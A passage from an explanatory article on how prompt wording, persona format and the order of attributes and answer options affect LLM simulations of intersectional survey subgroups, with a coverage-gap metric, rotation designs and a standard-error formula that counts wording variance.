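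The counts of significant differences exaggerate how much the cues matter in practice. In the personal-conflict task alone, the researchers ran 500 questions with five versions of each cue, three repeats and seven models, or about 52,500 answers per persona and cue. With that many answers, a gap of about one percentage point is significant. Many of the answers are to the same question, though, so they carry less information than independent answers would. Some gaps were still large, and answers for nonbinary personas could be more than five percentage points less accurate than those for men.

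The cue's position in the prompt also seemed to matter. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when identity appeared in the user's message, which comes after the system prompt and closer to the question. They note that Neumann and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Perhaps the effect of position has no consistent direction, as with Gemma's pairs, or perhaps a user who states their race seems to be asking for a tailored answer.

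An explicit label is probably still the better choice for simulations if the model needs to respond to identity at all. Weeber and colleagues cite Giorgi and colleagues (2024), who found that explicit statements moved models towards a group's views on social issues more than names did. But a stronger response isn't always more accurate, and models already exaggerate many differences between groups.

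### Mixing the wordings instead of choosing one

Researchers can avoid relying on one wording by varying it across simulated respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) did this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* for subgroups defined by up to eight attributes. They drew the subgroups from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies, keeping those with at least 100 real respondents. Of the 1,333 subgroups, 1,206 were intersectional, combining two or more attributes. The attributes came from the surveys' own categories, such as sex, age, religion and, in the election survey, race and party.

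Each of six models simulated 100 people per cell. Every simulated person was assigned one of three instructions, one of three persona formats (an interview, "you" sentences or "I" sentences) and a random order of attributes. The instruction, format and attribute order stayed fixed while the person answered 100 questions in random order. The prompt included up to three of the person's earlier answers, which the model had generated.

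The researchers wanted to know whether the simulated people resembled real people across the whole survey, not just question by question. For each real respondent they found the most similar simulated one, and then took the distance that covers 95% of real respondents. They divided this by the same distance between real respondents:

$$\text{coverage gap}=\frac{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest simulated person})}{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest other real person})}.$$

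Another sample of real people scores about 1. If 95% of respondents have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but a simulated person only within 0.25, the score is 1.25.

All six models scored worse than the human benchmark, at 1.20 to 1.28 on the values survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the election survey. Drawing each answer independently from the cell's real distribution did better than all six, at 1.16 and 1.25, even though it produces simulated people whose answers are connected only through their shared attributes. A statistical model that also kept the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods use the real answers they are meant to reproduce, so they are only reference points.

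Existing measures can miss this failure. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) proposed checking whether groups' average answers to different questions rise and fall together as they do among real groups, and applied the check to ten groups with one defining trait each. The check can't detect a group of incoherent individuals, because shuffling the members' answers to a question doesn't change the group's average. When Kumagae and Kaneko applied the check, their independent draws scored 0.994 on the values survey, almost the same as real data.

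Mixing prompt formats and attribute orders makes it less likely that one badly chosen format caused the poor coverage. But Kumagae and Kaneko report only results pooled over all formats and orders, so their results don't show whether wording matters. A good format and a bad one could average out to the same score as two mediocre ones.

One of the three instructions told the model that others would read its choice and that the goal was to convince them it came from the persona. This may encourage caricature by favoring the answer that most people expect from, for example, a Black Republican. About a third of the simulated people got this instruction, but their answers are pooled with everyone else's.

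Mixing formats can also distort the variety within a group. If one format makes people sound more trusting, the third of the simulated group that gets it will give more trusting answers on question after question, as if they shared a personality trait. The group then looks more diverse, but the extra diversity comes from the prompt. It narrows the coverage gap only if some real people give those combinations of answers.

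The experiment doesn't settle whether longer lists helped. On the values survey, the coverage gap tended to grow with the number of attributes, but the cells also changed and shrank, from 2,594 people with no attributes to a median of 114 with eight, so the researchers don't attribute the trend to the added attributes. Giving the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the gap for every model on both surveys, for example from 1.27 to 1.16 for Llama-3.3-70B on the election survey. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its answers, had less effect than changing the prompt's content and never changed a model's gap by more than 0.033.

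### The order of the answers is a separate problem

Researchers can reorder both the persona's attributes and the answer options in a survey prompt, and the two changes can cause different errors. Reordering the attributes may change which identity influences the answer. Even if the model uses every identity correctly, reordering the options may change the answer because models can be biased toward a particular letter or position.

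Studies of intersectional personas have only partly controlled the order of answer options. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used only the survey's original order, and Lutz and colleagues left the order uncontrolled to save computing time. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffled options that have no natural order, such as a list of religions, but kept scales in sequence. A scale can't be shuffled sensibly, but it can be reversed, so that it starts with "not at all" instead of "a lot".

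A model's tendency to choose the first option doesn't necessarily distort the difference between groups. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of Black Republicans support a policy when "support" is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. If its estimates for white Republicans are 70% and 60%, the difference is 10 points either way, although the levels are wrong in at least one version. But the order probably matters less when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If the estimates for white Republicans are instead 95% and 94%, reversing the options widens the difference from 35 to 44 points.

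The order of the answer options could affect results for intersectional subgroups more than for others, because a model's predictions may be less certain for Black Republicans, for example, than for Republicans in general. Reversing the options for every subgroup would show whether the effect is larger for intersectional ones.

### What a fair test of order would cost

Seven attributes can appear in 5,040 orders (7!), and eight in 40,320. Instead of testing them all, a researcher can start with one order, move the first attribute to the end, and repeat until the original order returns. With seven attributes, this gives seven orders, and each attribute appears once in every position.

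These rotations preserve most of the original sequence. If party directly follows race in the original list, it still does in six of the seven versions. Adding the reverse of each rotation partly fixes this, giving 14 orders in which each attribute appears twice in every position and race comes before party half the time. Neighbouring attributes still stay together in most orders, so a researcher who suspects that particular pairs interact would also need a few random orders.

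The test also needs repeats of each order, to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs:

$$\text{order effect}=TV(\text{different orders})-TV(\text{same order, repeated}).$$

The number of simulated respondents has to be the same in both comparisons, since smaller samples are further apart by chance.

Testing 100 subgroups on 100 questions, with 14 attribute orders and five runs of each, would take 700,000 calls if each call estimates a subgroup's whole answer distribution. Testing all 5,040 orders would take 252 million. Kumagae and Kaneko made 13.3 million calls per model in their main experiment and spent about $11,160 on commercial models, including several extra experiments. At their average price per call, the 14-order test would cost less than $300.

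An easier first check could use data like theirs. Each simulated person's attributes were listed in random order, so if the prompts were saved, a researcher could compare the answers of people whose race came first with those of people whose race came last. Each cell has few people, but averaging over hundreds of cells could reveal a consistent effect of position.

Testing whether one order is more accurate than another requires human data, although measuring how much the answers change does not. Few combinations of attributes have enough real respondents for such a test. In the 2024 election survey, only one combination of eight attributes had at least 100. Unless there is good evidence for a particular order, averaging over the 14 orders is safer than picking one.

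### Counting wording as part of the uncertainty

Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers per question for each persona, which gives a standard error of only 2.2 percentage points if half of the answers are yes. But all the answers from one prompt share any error its wording causes, so drawing more of them only gives a more precise estimate of what that prompt produces.

Suppose reasonable wordings of a prompt give different levels of support for a policy among Black Republicans, with a standard deviation of 5 points between wordings. A researcher draws N simulated respondents in total, spread evenly over W wordings. The standard error of the average is then

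$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and p is the share who support the policy. With 1,000 respondents, p near one half and only one wording, the second term alone suggests a 95% margin of about 3 points. Including the first term raises it to about 10. Spreading the same 1,000 respondents over ten wordings reduces it to about 4.4, with no additional calls.

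The 5 points are invented but plausible. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' marketing test, changing only the length and format of personas moved accuracy by up to about 10 points. The value will differ between questions, groups and models, so researchers have to estimate it for their own study. They need more than one wording to do this, and even ten give only a rough estimate.

The wordings should also differ enough to test whether the answers are stable. Lutz and colleagues' results suggest that only replacing "You are" with "Act as" would make a simulation look more stable than it is, because changing the format had a larger effect. A reasonable set of prompts would vary the format, the order of the attributes and the order of the answer options.

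To compare two groups, the researcher should use the same wordings for both and calculate the difference between the groups separately for each wording. The spread of these differences shows how much the comparison depends on the prompt. If simulated Black Republicans are more supportive than simulated white Republicans in five wordings and less supportive in the other five, the simulation hasn't established a difference, however many respondents it contains.

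Averaging over wordings can't remove an error that they all share. If every version of the prompt gives race too little weight, the average will too, and the margin of error won't include that mistake. Researchers can detect it only by comparing the simulated answers with real ones. But when the subgroup is small, real answers are a poor way to choose between wordings. If a researcher tries nine wordings and keeps the one that best fits thirty Black Republicans, it may fit best only because its errors happen to match the sample's.
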